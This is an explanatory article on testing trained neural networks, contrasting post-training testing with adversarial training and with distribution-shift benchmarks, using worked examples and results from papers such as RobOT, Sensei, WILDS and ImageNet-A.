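# Testing deep learning models after training: how it verifies a model, and how it differs from adversarial training and from measuring distribution shift

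## What does it mean to verify a trained network by testing it?

Deep learning testing means running a trained neural network on chosen inputs, without changing the network, to find cases where it does something it should not. Most of the vocabulary comes from software testing, although, unlike an ordinary program, a network follows rules that nobody wrote down. The field is young. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 144 papers, 85% of which had appeared since 2016. It defines its subject as any activity designed to reveal bugs in a machine learning system, which may be in the data, the training program or the underlying software library. The subject here is only the trained network, which testers call the model under test.

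### From pixels to a label

Image classifiers are a convenient example, and much of the early research used them. The classifier in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) takes a picture of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values each, or 786,432 numbers in all. It outputs 1,000 numbers, one for each kind of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each output number is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1, the numbers add up to 1, and the category with the highest confidence is the prediction.

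A neural network has layers of neurons between its input and its output. Each neuron multiplies every value from the layer before by a number called a weight, then adds up the products and one more number, its bias. In the most common design, it then replaces a negative result with zero. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers as input, and all its biases are zero. If the input is 0 and 1, the three neurons of the first hidden layer, with weights (4, 1), (0, −2) and (−1, 1), compute 1, −2 and 1 and pass on 1, 0 and 1. The three neurons of the next layer, with weights (2, −7, 1), (3, 6, −5) and (−1, 4, 9), compute 3, −2 and 8 and pass on 3, 0 and 8. A last layer turns such numbers into one score per category. A classifier for photographs does the same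 kind of arithmetic with millions of weights.

To train a network, developers take pictures that people have labelled, then repeatedly measure how far the network's outputs are from the labels and shift every weight slightly to shrink the gap. They hold back some of the labelled pictures. Since these play no part in training, the network cannot have memorised them, and its accuracy on them is a fair estimate of how it will do on new pictures from the same source. Dunn and colleagues point out that held-out accuracy covers only data of exactly the kind the network trained on. It is also an average, so it doesn't identify the particular inputs on which the model goes wrong, which are what a tester in the sense meant here is looking for.

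### Failures and faults

A failure is a wrong output on one input. In Dunn and colleagues' formal definition, a test fails when f(x) ≠ O(x), where f(x) is the network's prediction for the picture x and O(x) is the correct label. For example, labelling a picture of a castle "palace" is a failure.

A fault is the property of a model that causes a set of failures. Dunn and colleagues deliberately created one by training a classifier on a few hundred pictures of castles and palaces, labelled "palace" if the sky was clear and "castle" if it was cloudy, so that the network would tell the two apart by the weather. To check that it did, they used two small held-out sets. They expected the network to do well on the first, which had the same pairing of label and sky, and badly on the second, which had the pairing reversed. Only the second set exposes the fault, because the network would have had high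 accuracy on held-out pictures with the original pairing.

If a network misclassifies every castle under a blue sky, a thousand such failures still come from one fault. Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026), in *CAFD*, call it highly misleading to compare testing methods by the number of failures they find, because many inputs may fail for the same reason. They count faults instead, using a technique that clusters failing images by visual similarity and treats each cluster as one root cause. They support that last step by inspecting the clusters by eye, so the fault count is an estimate that depends on what the clustering treats as similar.

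Humbatova and colleagues, cited in *TopoMap* (2025), instead define a fault as a component's inadequacy for its task caused by a human mistake in development or training. By this definition, the sky-reading classifier is faulty because somebody mislabelled the data. This is useful to a developer who wants to avoid repeating the mistake, but less useful to a tester, who may have only the finished network to examine. There may also have been no identifiable mistake, since Dunn and colleagues consider it very common, if not inevitable, for collected data to contain irrelevant features that happen to predict the label. Locating the fault in the model avoids these problems, but the fault can then be hard to state exactly, because a real network may rely on some texture or combination of pixel values for which people have no word.

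### Why the weights do not give the fault away

A programmer who suspects a mistake in ordinary software can read the code. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how a trained network differs, using a program that computes the sine of a number. The hand-written version adds up the terms of a known series, x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! and so on, in a short loop. If the programmer had typed a plus for a minus, a reviewer who knew the series could point to the line. A network can learn to compute the sine from examples, but it contains no line for the third term. The toy network above has fifteen weights in its first two steps, and a reader can check every multiplication without finding a weight that stands for a rule.

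Anthropic's 2023 *Decomposing language models into understandable components* says that researchers know the mathematics of a trained network exactly but not why it produces the behaviour they observe, which makes failures hard to diagnose. Testers also cannot easily check a network one piece at a time, as programmers do with unit tests. Zhang and colleagues note that a learned system's behaviour emerges from the whole, and that it is less obvious how to divide it into parts than it is with ordinary software.

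Some of what was unreadable in 2021 is now readable. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small number of neurons can account for a computation in a language model, and presents a method for tracing computations through them. Neurons do as well on this measure, sparsity, as the units extracted by a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that researchers had thought necessary because they usually assumed that single neurons mix unrelated concepts. But tracing begins with a behaviour that someone has already chosen to study. Reviewers still have no way to go through a large network and list its unknown faults, so running the network remains the practical way to look for them.

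### Adversarial examples and bounded perturbations

Some failures look absurd to a person. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, a 2019 DeepMind article by Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, shows a photograph of a sloth that a classifier labels correctly with more than 99% confidence. When carefully calculated noise is added, the same classifier labels it a race car, again with more than 99% confidence. The noise changes no pixel by more than 0.0078, which is about two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

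Such an input is an adversarial example. Tambon and colleagues define it as a crafted input x′ for which the prediction differs from the prediction for the original x, although the distance between x′ and x is below a limit so small that a person cannot tell them apart. The change from x to x′ is a list of numbers d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, one for each number in the picture. A norm is a rule that turns this list into a single size, which measures the distance. The literature mostly uses two norms.

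The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number:

‖d‖∞ = max(|d₁|, |d₂|, …, |dₙ|)

The l-2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

‖d‖₂ = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²)

A bounded perturbation is a change whose norm stays below a fixed limit, usually written ε. In 2021, Dunn and colleagues gave typical ImageNet limits of 16/255 for the l-infinity norm and 3 for the l-2 norm. They noted that an l-2 change of 22 can turn the picture into one of something else, so the old label is no longer correct.

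The choice of norm affects which inputs a test allows. If noise shifts all 786,432 numbers of a picture by 0.0078, the change has an l-infinity size of 0.0078, well within the l-infinity limit, but an l-2 size of about 6.9, more than twice the l-2 limit. If only one colour value changes, from 0 to 1, both sizes are 1, which is within the l-2 limit but far above the l-infinity limit. A network that passes a test under one norm may therefore never have been tested on inputs that the other allows.

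Testers like bounded perturbations because a change too small to see leaves the correct label the same, so they don't have to label the new input. But this limits the search to inputs close to the original. Turning a clear sky cloudy changes many pixels by a large amount, so these tests cannot find the fault in the castle classifier.

### Two uses of "verification"

Researchers disagree about whether testing a trained network counts as verifying it. In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (2017), Goodfellow and Papernot define testing as evaluating a system in several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as giving a convincing argument that the system will behave properly across a very wide range of situations, including ones that nobody has tried. They were concerned with security, because an attacker can send inputs that no tester tried, and the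 number of failures found is only a lower bound on how many exist. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say a verification technique must supply a provable guarantee, while testing gives up that guarantee in order to handle large networks.

This narrow use is current. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a contest in which software tools receive a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for either proving the property or finding an input that violates it, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply the violating input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. So even in a contest of proofs, one of the two kinds of right answer is what a tester would call a failing test. Ladner and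 colleagues still describe the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

Tambon and colleagues use "verification" more widely. They reviewed 217 papers on how one might certify learned components of cars and aircraft, certification being a third party's written assurance that a product meets its requirements. They define verification as any mechanism for checking, "formally or not", that a model respects a set of specifications, which includes both proof and testing. Verification methods do not act on the model. Techniques that change the training to make a network sturdier are classed as robustness, although that category also includes some studies that only measure how finished networks cope with corrupted images. This distinction matches the position of a certifier, who has to judge a product as delivered.

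The *Outline* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a plan for a standard, takes a similar view. It treats verification as the goal of establishing that a system meets its specified requirements, and testing as one of several evaluation methods. It also notes that people use key terms inconsistently, even within AI. With its draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), NIST again asked for comments on what testing and verification should mean.

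From here on, "verification" means checking a finished model against required properties, by testing or by proof, and "formal verification" means mathematical proof alone. The main reason for using the wider meaning is practical. NIST considers formal verification of large models "not generally achievable", so if only proof counted, little could be called verification for the networks that people use most. The risk is that readers may take "verified" as a guarantee.

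### Testing, training and proving

Kohli and colleagues divide the same subject into three tasks. They borrow the programmer's definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with the specification. A specification here is a relationship that must hold between a network's inputs and outputs, such as that small perturbations don't change the label, or that predictions obey the laws of physics. The first task is to test whether a network is consistent with its specifications, preferably by searching for the worst case instead of sampling at random. The second is to train networks to be consistent with their specifications. The third is to prove that a network is consistent with them for all the inputs in question.

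Testing and proving count as verification because they leave the network's weights unchanged. Adversarial training uses some of the same search methods, but it is a form of training. It builds a search for failures into the training objective and adjusts the weights to minimize the maximum loss over the inputs searched.

DeepMind's 2018 tests of agents that had learned to navigate simulated mazes show what the first task can add to an average score. The agents matched human performance on average, and random sampling almost never produced a maze on which they were likely to fail. A deliberate search found such mazes, including some surprisingly simple ones in which the agents never reached the goal.

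The specification for the maze agents was easy to state, because a computer can check whether an agent reached the goal. Most tasks are harder to specify. "Give the correct label" is about the simplest specification an image classifier could have, yet nobody can write down which of all possible pictures show a castle. If they could, there would have been no need to train a network. A tester therefore first needs an oracle, which is anything that supplies the right answer or at least reveals that an answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues list identifying an oracle among the basic activities of testing, along with generating test inputs and judging whether the tests are adequate.

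Testers need a rule for deciding when they have tested enough, called an adequacy criterion. They cannot try every possible picture, because with 256 levels for each colour value, the number of possible 512-by-512 pictures has almost 1.9 million digits. Running every line of code at least once, the programmer's rule of thumb, is not enough because a single picture typically sends the computation through every layer of the classifier. Testers also need a source of inputs. Held-out pictures come with labels but are few and resemble the training data. Altered copies are plentiful, but the original labels stay correct only if the alterations preserve what the picture shows. Entirely new pictures can differ in any respect, but the tester has to establish the correct label for each one.

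## How does testing differ from adversarial training?

Adversarial training searches for failures repeatedly while the network is still learning and uses each result to change the weights, whereas testing leaves the weights unchanged. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote adversarial training as one formula, in which the search and the learning are separate parts.

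### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small, the loss being a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss near each example small, on average:

min_θ E_(x,y)∼D [ max_δ∈S L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

In the formula, L(θ, x + δ, y) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the example x plus a change δ, where y is the correct label. S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those with an l-infinity norm of at most ε. The inner maximisation finds the change in S that gives the highest loss. E is the average of this highest loss over examples drawn from D, the source of the data, and the outer minimisation finds the weights that make this average lowest.

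During the inner maximisation the weights stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues identify it with the problem of attacking a given network, and a tester who uses bounded perturbations has the same problem to solve. The simplest method is the fast gradient sign method. It works out, for each number in the input, whether raising that number would raise or lower the loss, and then moves every number by the full ε in the harmful direction:

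x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of this kind and, whenever a step leaves the allowed set, moves the input back into it.

The outer minimisation treats x′ as a training example with the old label y and adjusts the weights to lower its loss, so the next search runs against a slightly different network. By the end of training, the search has found failures in thousands of versions of the network that nobody will use, and developers normally have no reason to keep the inputs that caused them. Adversarial training therefore produces a more robust network but no record of what was wrong with it, while testing produces a list of failures in the weights that people will run.

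Adversarial training and testing also differ in how long they can search for inputs that make the model fail. During training, ten search steps add ten gradient calculations per example to every weight update, so developers have a reason to keep the search short. A tester runs the search only on the finished model and can let it run longer.

If the worst loss really is low for an example, no change in S can fool the network on it. Mądry and colleagues call this a guarantee, but it covers only the changes in S, and it depends on finding the true maximum, which projected gradient descent may miss. They restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were tightly bunched, with no outliers. This suggests that the search usually comes close to the maximum, but as they say, it does not exclude an isolated point with a much higher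 loss. Their training also did not remove all the failures that they could find. Against the strongest attacks in that 2017 study, their best network for handwritten digits (the MNIST data set) was right more than 89% of the time, and their network for small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) was right 46% of the time.

### One failure, tested and trained on

A classifier with two inputs and no hidden layers is small enough to test and adversarially train by hand. It multiplies the inputs by the weights (1, −0.5), adds the results to get a score, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Suppose the true class is positive whenever the first input exceeds 0.4, regardless of the second. The example (1, 1) is then positive, and the classifier classifies it correctly with a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

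Suppose each input can change by up to 0.4. Lowering the first input lowers the score because its weight is positive, and raising the second also lowers it because its weight is negative. The worst allowed input is therefore (0.6, 1.4), which the fast gradient sign method reaches in one step. Its score is 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so the classifier outputs "negative", although the right answer is still "positive" because 0.6 is above 0.4.

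A tester records (0.6, 1.4) as a failure and does not change the model. This model is small enough that we can also see that it fails because it gives weight to the second input, which is irrelevant to the true class.

Adversarial training uses the same input to move the weights. With the hinge loss, a common choice for such classifiers, a training step on a positive example with a low score adds the input, times the step size, to the weights. A step of size 0.5 gives:

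(1, −0.5) + 0.5 × (0.6, 1.4) = (1.3, 0.2)

The input that failed now scores 0.78 + 0.28 = 1.06. The model also gets every other input within 0.4 of (1, 1) right, since the lowest score among them is 0.9, at (0.6, 0.6). The repair is complete as far as this example shows.

The correct label for the input (0.2, 1) is negative. The old classifier scored it 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which was correct, but the new one scores it 0.26 + 0.2 = 0.46 and gets it wrong. The old classifier was right only because its faulty second weight pulled the score below zero. The step that repaired the earlier failure also changed that weight, which caused this new error.

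A step of size 0.1 would have avoided this damage. It would have given the weights (1.06, −0.36), which classify both inputs correctly, with scores of about 0.13 and −0.15. But a developer would have had to test the model on (0.2, 1) to find out that the larger step was harmful. The training objective averages over all the training examples, so training would tend to counteract the harm if (0.2, 1) were one of them, but not if the data lacked that input.

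The limit of 0.4 cannot apply everywhere either. Around (0.2, 1), it would allow (0.6, 1), whose correct label is positive, unlike that of (0.2, 1). Adversarial training with that limit would teach the network a wrong label, and a tester would count a correct answer as a failure. Both procedures assume that no change in S alters the correct answer.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trained networks of two sizes on CIFAR-10 with varying emphasis on robustness. At both sizes, more emphasis on robustness raised accuracy under attack but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures.

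### Does training against pixel changes remove other faults?

Developers usually take S to be a set of small pixel changes. Two experiments on ImageNet classifiers suggest that the faults behind failures on these changes are largely different from those that broader tests expose. Adversarial training on pixel changes may therefore leave many faults for a separate search to find.

*Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020) compared four classifiers. Two had no adversarial training: ResNet50, a standard design, and EfficientNet-B4, the most accurate classifier whose weights the researchers could obtain. The other two were ResNet50s adversarially trained against pixel changes, one with an l-2 limit and one with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. They correctly classified only 58% and 55% of unaltered pictures, compared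 with 76% for the standard ResNet50.

The test pictures came from a generative model, a network that produces new pictures layer by layer. Altering the values in its early layers changes coarse features, such as a building's shape, and altering those in later layers changes fine features, such as a brick's texture. For each picture, the researchers picked a wrong label at random and gradually raised the limit on the size of the alteration until the classifier gave that label. They measured this size by the change in the generative model's internal values, not in the pixels. The larger the alteration needed, the more robust the classifier. Five people voted on whether each altered picture still showed the original object.

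The averages that Dunn and colleagues found are comparable within a column, but not between columns:

| Classifier | First six layers (coarse) | Middle six layers | Last six layers (fine) | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, standard | 89 | 4.2 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| EfficientNet-B4, standard | 97 | 22 | 24 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained against l-2 changes | 33 | 21 | 141 | 36 |
| ResNet50, trained against l-infinity changes | 29 | 22 | 102 | 35 |

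Adversarial training greatly improved robustness to changes in fine features but reduced it for coarse features. The coarse alterations that fooled the adversarially trained ResNet50s were about a third of the size that the standard ResNet50 withstood. Dunn and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that standard classifiers depend mostly on texture, and that training against pixel changes forces a network to depend on coarse features instead, including unreliable ones.

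The adversarially trained classifiers are less accurate on unaltered pictures, but this does not make them easier to fool in every way, because their figures in the fine column are more than ten times those of the standard ResNet50. The finding also fits earlier work by Yin and colleagues (2019), who found classifiers of this kind less robust to artificial fog.

This finding may not hold for every task. On MNIST, adversarial training neither improved nor worsened robustness to coarse changes, perhaps because pictures of single digits have few coarse features to vary. The ImageNet samples were small, with 95 to 161 pictures for each classifier and group of layers. A generative model can also fail to learn some of the variation in its training data, and this method cannot test a classifier on variation the model never produces.

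In the 2021 paper with the castle classifier, Dunn and colleagues asked more directly whether the two kinds of test expose the same faults. They generated failing inputs for a standard classifier in two ways, by bounded pixel changes and by changes to coarse features. Then they gave those same inputs to the two adversarially trained ResNet50s, which had in effect already had a repair for pixel failures. If one set of faults lay behind both kinds of failure, the repair should have worked about equally well on both. (The 2020 paper gives the l-2 limit used in training as 0.3 and the 2021 paper gives it as 3. Accuracy under attack is 35% in both, so one figure is probably a misprint.)

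On inputs made to fool EfficientNet-B4, the adversarially trained classifiers correctly classified 56% and 53% of the pixel tests but only 27% and 24% of the feature tests. On inputs made to fool the standard ResNet50, they correctly classified 36% and 32% of the pixel tests and 25% and 22% of the feature tests.

The EfficientNet result is stronger than the ResNet50 result. The classifiers' scores of 56% and 53% are close to their accuracy on unaltered photographs, so pixel changes aimed at EfficientNet seem to have hardly affected them, whereas the feature changes clearly did. The ResNet50 gap is less certain because nobody checked the labels of these particular pictures. Dunn and colleagues relied on their earlier finding that about 80% of such tests keep the original label. If the other 20% showed something else and the classifiers were marked wrong on all of them, accuracy on the valid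 feature tests would be 25/0.8, or about 31%, and 22/0.8, or about 28%. The gap would then be only four or five points. The same correction leaves a gap of more than 20 points for EfficientNet.

The researchers also reported no control showing how another standard classifier would have done on the same inputs, so it is unclear how many of the feature failures any new model would have shared. All these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for models made robust by newer methods. For the models in the experiments, though, training against pixel changes was no substitute for testing with other kinds of change.

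### Feeding failures back into training

Testers can give the failures they find to developers, who add them to the training data and train the network further. Unlike in adversarial training, the search for failures begins only after the network has been trained, and retraining produces a new model.

DeepXplore, an early testing tool, looks for inputs on which several networks disagree and can label them by majority vote. One trial added 100 such inputs to the 60,000 training images of three small digit classifiers and trained them for five more passes through the data. Their accuracy rose by 1 to 3 percentage points more than it did with the same number of random or adversarial examples. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, object that such evaluations measured validation accuracy, not robustness, and that developers should not assume that robustness improves.

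RobOT is a tool that puts testing and retraining in a loop. A developer states how robust the network has to be. The tool generates failing inputs by making small changes to known images, adds them to the training data, retrains the network, and measures its accuracy on a separate set of attacked images. It repeats this until the network meets the requirement or the budget runs out.

RobOT selects inputs according to how they affect the loss, since Wang and colleagues expect retraining on high-loss inputs to improve the network most. They compared it with a tool that tries to activate as many neurons as possible, running both for 20 minutes on each of four data sets. The other tool produced more failing inputs, an average of 17,864 against RobOT's 13,667. But retraining on RobOT's inputs raised accuracy under attack by an average of 51 percentage points, compared with 34 for the other tool's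 inputs. The number of failing inputs a tool finds is therefore a poor guide to how much retraining on them will improve the network. Inputs selected to improve the network may also not be the ones that best reveal how many different faults it has.

*Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) moved the search back into the original training. Its tool, Sensei, uses the min-max objective, but S contains natural variations such as rotations, shifts and changes of brightness. Even slight variations can matter. In the paper's opening example, rotating a picture of a traffic sign by one degree makes a network misclassify it. Following the gradient works poorly for rotations because the loss rises and falls irregularly as the picture turns, so Sensei uses genetic search, a method taken from software testing. On each pass through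 the data, it makes a few variants of every picture, trains the network on the one with the highest loss, and uses that one as the starting point for the next pass.

Sensei improved accuracy on such variations for all 15 networks, by 5.5% on average and at most 11.9%, compared with the best earlier method. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications* describes a trial on a company's own images of graphical user interfaces, in which augmentation by genetic search also produced a more robust image classifier than two random methods did. Although Sensei contains a test generator, using it is still training, because the variants are used to adjust the network's weights rather than to test a fixed model.

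### Why a failure counts as evidence only once

An input that exposed a failure, like a held-out picture, is fair evidence only until it is added to the training data. If the retrained network gets that input right, the fault may be gone, or the network may have learned the right answer for that input and little else, and rerunning the input cannot show which. In the two-input example, the retrained classifier passes on (0.6, 1.4), but a developer who reran only that test would not learn how it handles (0.2, 1).

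Fresh inputs are better evidence than the ones used in training, but their value depends on how the two differ. Suppose a tester finds 300 pictures of castles under clear skies that a network labels "palace", and the developers retrain on 200 of them and keep back 100. A good score on the 100 would show that the repair extends to other castles under clear skies. It would be no evidence about any other fault, because all 300 failures came from the same one.

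The RobOT experiments show how large the difference can be. Wang and colleagues retrained networks on examples from two attack methods and validated them on images made by the same methods with the same settings. When they tested the retrained networks on inputs from three other testing tools, accuracy was on average 19, 26 and 23 percentage points lower than on the validation images. On CIFAR-10, the retrained networks correctly classified fewer than one in five of the inputs from each tool, averaged over the ways of selecting training inputs. The researchers concluded that attack examples alone are not enough for retraining, which needs more varied tests.

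A loop can also make the score on a validation set less reliable, even if that set never enters the training data. RobOT stops when the score on that set reaches the target, so a score that is high by chance can end the process too early. This hardly matters over two or three rounds, but over many rounds the final score will tend to overstate the model's performance. A developer who wants an unbiased figure needs one more set of inputs, kept out of the loop and used once at the end.

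Retraining also makes earlier test results out of date, because the new weights can fail on inputs that the old weights handled. A tester therefore has to rerun every test, including those the old model passed. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary images after retraining on attack examples and found little loss. The largest drop among their four data sets was from 88.8% to 87.1%.

### The case for retraining anyway

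Wang and colleagues argue that testing a network without retraining it misses the purpose of testing, which is to improve the system. In ordinary software, a test that reveals a bug is useful because a programmer can patch the bug. Developers have to retrain a network to fix it, so on this view a failing input is useful only if training on it improves the network.

That view is reasonable for a developer but too narrow for testing in general. A certifier, for example, may be unable to retrain the model. A failure can also be a reason to delay a release or restrict where people use the model, even if training on it would not help.

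*Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) provides some of the better evidence that retraining works, because it measured the effect on real photographs rather than on the kind of images its tool generates. The tool, DESIGNATE, tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, building and so on. It searches over camera positions and directions in a driving simulator, and a generative model turns the simulator's map of each scene into a realistic picture. The map also supplies the correct labels. The search favors pictures that the network labels badly and that differ from one another. According to a later paper, *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025), developers can inspect these pictures to learn when the network might fail, or use them for retraining.

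Attaoui and colleagues added up to 900 of the generated pictures to 2,975 real training photographs and retrained the network, repeating the experiment ten times. They tested it on separate real photographs. Its score, from 0 to 1, was the number of pixels it correctly marked as car, divided by the number that it marked as car or that really showed a car. The median score rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Retraining on the original photographs alone gave 0.84, and retraining with realistic pictures from randomly chosen camera positions gave 0.85, so most of the gain came from the choice of pictures and not from further training or extra data.

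They repeated the study on pictures of the surface of Mars, scoring each picture by its average overlap across types of ground. The median rose from 0.44 to 0.53, but checking only the median would have missed that the network got worse on the pictures it had handled best. The 75th percentile fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Retraining on the original Mars pictures alone lowered it further, to 0.63, so the generated pictures probably did not cause the drop.

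The weakest results on the street photographs improved too. The overlap that 95% of photographs exceeded rose from 0 to 0.34. The minimum stayed at 0, so the retrained network still marked no car pixels correctly on at least one photograph.

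## How does testing differ from measuring performance under distribution shift?

Researchers who measure performance under distribution shift want to know how a network usually performs on data that differ from its training data, while testers look for exceptions. In the street-scene experiment, the median score describes the network's usual performance and the minimum describes an exception.

### An average and a single input

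Let Q be a distribution of inputs and correct labels other than the one the model was trained on, such as street scenes from another country. Shift evaluation estimates the average loss over Q:

E_(x,y)∼Q [ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

If the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, this average is the error rate. A tester wants to know whether a failing input exists:

∃ x ∈ V such that f(x) ≠ O(x)

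Here V is the set of valid inputs, those the model is supposed to handle, and O(x) is the correct output. Q does not appear in this condition, so a very rare input counts as much as a common one, whereas in the average the rare input has almost no weight.

Measuring performance under distribution shift estimates an average over Q, so a larger sample makes the estimate more precise and no single input determines the result. In testing, one valid failing input is enough to prove that failures exist, but however many inputs the model answers correctly, it may still fail on the next one.

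### New photographs, new places and artificial fog

The most direct way to build a shift benchmark is to collect new data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the collection of ImageNet's test pictures as closely as they could. They took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, at around the same time as the originals. They had paid online workers check the photographs under the original instructions, then drew 10,000 for the new set, ImageNetV2. Classifiers were roughly 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it than on the original test set, and the best one fell from 83% to 72%.

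Random sampling could explain only about one point of that drop. Developers' years of tuning classifiers to the old test pictures does not seem to explain the rest. If it did, later classifiers, which had probably been tuned more, should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. Instead, each extra point of accuracy on the old pictures came with about 1.1 extra points on the new ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures in their pool, accuracies returned almost to their original levels. The way people choose pictures can therefore shift average accuracy by ten points, even in a careful copy of a data set.

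Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten data sets with shifts that occur in practice. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals, cameras or regions of the world:

P = Σ_d q_d P_d

P_d is the distribution of data within domain d, and q_d is that domain's share of the mixture. A shift changes q_d. In some of the data sets, the test domains are absent from training (q_d = 0), as when a network learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another. The usual score is the average performance in the new domains. In other data sets, the same domains occur in training and testing but in different proportions, and the score is the performance in the worst domain. One classifier of satellite pictures scored 32.8%, its accuracy in Africa, although it was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas.

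A worst-domain score is closer than an overall average to what a tester wants, but it is still an average within the domain. The WILDS results also cannot show how much shifts usually reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues included only data sets on which performance dropped substantially. They had looked at other data sets without a substantial drop, including one on recognising objects from a car in different locations.

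Artificial corruptions are cheaper than new photographs because the old labels carry over. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as average accuracy over a set C of corruptions:

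E_c∼C [ P_(x,y)∼D ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which is accuracy under the worst small change:

min_‖δ‖<b P_(x,y)∼D ( f(x + δ) = y )

Taken literally, this second formula applies the same δ to every picture, but attackers usually calculate a new δ for each one. The important difference is that an attacker fits δ to the classifier, whereas the same fog is used to test every classifier.

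Hendrycks and Dietterich scored a classifier by dividing its errors on each of 15 corruptions by those of AlexNet, an older network, and averaging the ratios. ResNet50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean pictures but about 77% as many on corrupted ones, so its advantage was smaller on corrupted pictures. The score weights all 15 corruptions equally, however often they occur in real photographs. To get an error rate for a particular product, a developer would have to reweight the corruptions by the product's operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in actual use.

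### Pictures chosen because a model fails on them

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes how ImageNet-A was built by searching for photographs that classifiers get wrong. The researchers downloaded many photographs for 200 ImageNet categories and ran two ResNet50 classifiers on them. They deleted every picture that either classifier got right on any of ten crops, or for which either assigned the correct category more than 15% confidence. To keep the errors varied, they kept at most 15 examples of each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. They checked by eye that each remaining picture was clear and showed only one of the categories. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the classifier filtering and 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions. The researchers selected 80 of these.

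These steps are close to testing, except that the researchers filtered existing photographs instead of generating inputs. But people use the resulting 7,500 pictures as a benchmark and report average accuracy on them. For the classifiers used for filtering, that average is close to zero by construction. For other classifiers, it measures how far they share ResNet50's failures, and in 2019 they shared most of them. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, got about 2% of the pictures right, whereas ordinary classifiers usually scored 90% or more on normal pictures of the same categories. The researchers estimated that people got about 90% of the ImageNet-A pictures right.

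An accuracy of 2% does not mean that DenseNet-121 would misclassify 98% of dragonflies in use. The filtering does not give a failure rate for ResNet50 either. About 11% of the downloaded dragonfly pictures remained after the classifiers filtered them, but some of those may have been mislabeled or shown several objects, and a picture that the classifier got wrong on nine crops and right on the tenth was deleted. ImageNet-A is better evidence of faults that classifiers share than of how often they fail. Hendrycks and colleagues noticed classifiers associating hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. They also found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on the set, which agrees with the later results on coarse features.

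The classifiers in these benchmark papers date from 2021 or earlier, so their scores illustrate what each benchmark measures but don't indicate how current models perform.

### What a benchmark of 10,000 inputs can miss

Suppose developers train a road-sign classifier in one country and want to use it in another. In the new country, one sign in 10,000 is half covered by snow, and the classifier misreads one in five of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it reads all the others correctly. Its error rate under the shifted distribution is then

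1/10,000 × 1/5 = 2/100,000

A benchmark of 10,000 pictures drawn independently from the new country contains no failures with probability

(1 − 0.00002)^10,000 ≈ 0.82

So about 82% of such benchmarks would give the classifier a perfect score. That score is very close to the true average accuracy of 99.998%. But if the cars that use the classifier read a million signs a day, they misread about 20 of them. The developers would need around 150,000 pictures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

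A tester who suspects that snow causes failures can photograph or generate only snowy signs. The model has a one-in-five chance of failing on each, so ten signs will reveal at least one failure with a probability of about 89%. That failure gives the tester a failing input and a good idea of the fault, but the 20% failure rate applies to snowy signs, not to all the signs on the road. If the snowy signs had come from a search that kept altering pictures until the model failed on one, the test would not even measure the failure rate on snowy signs.

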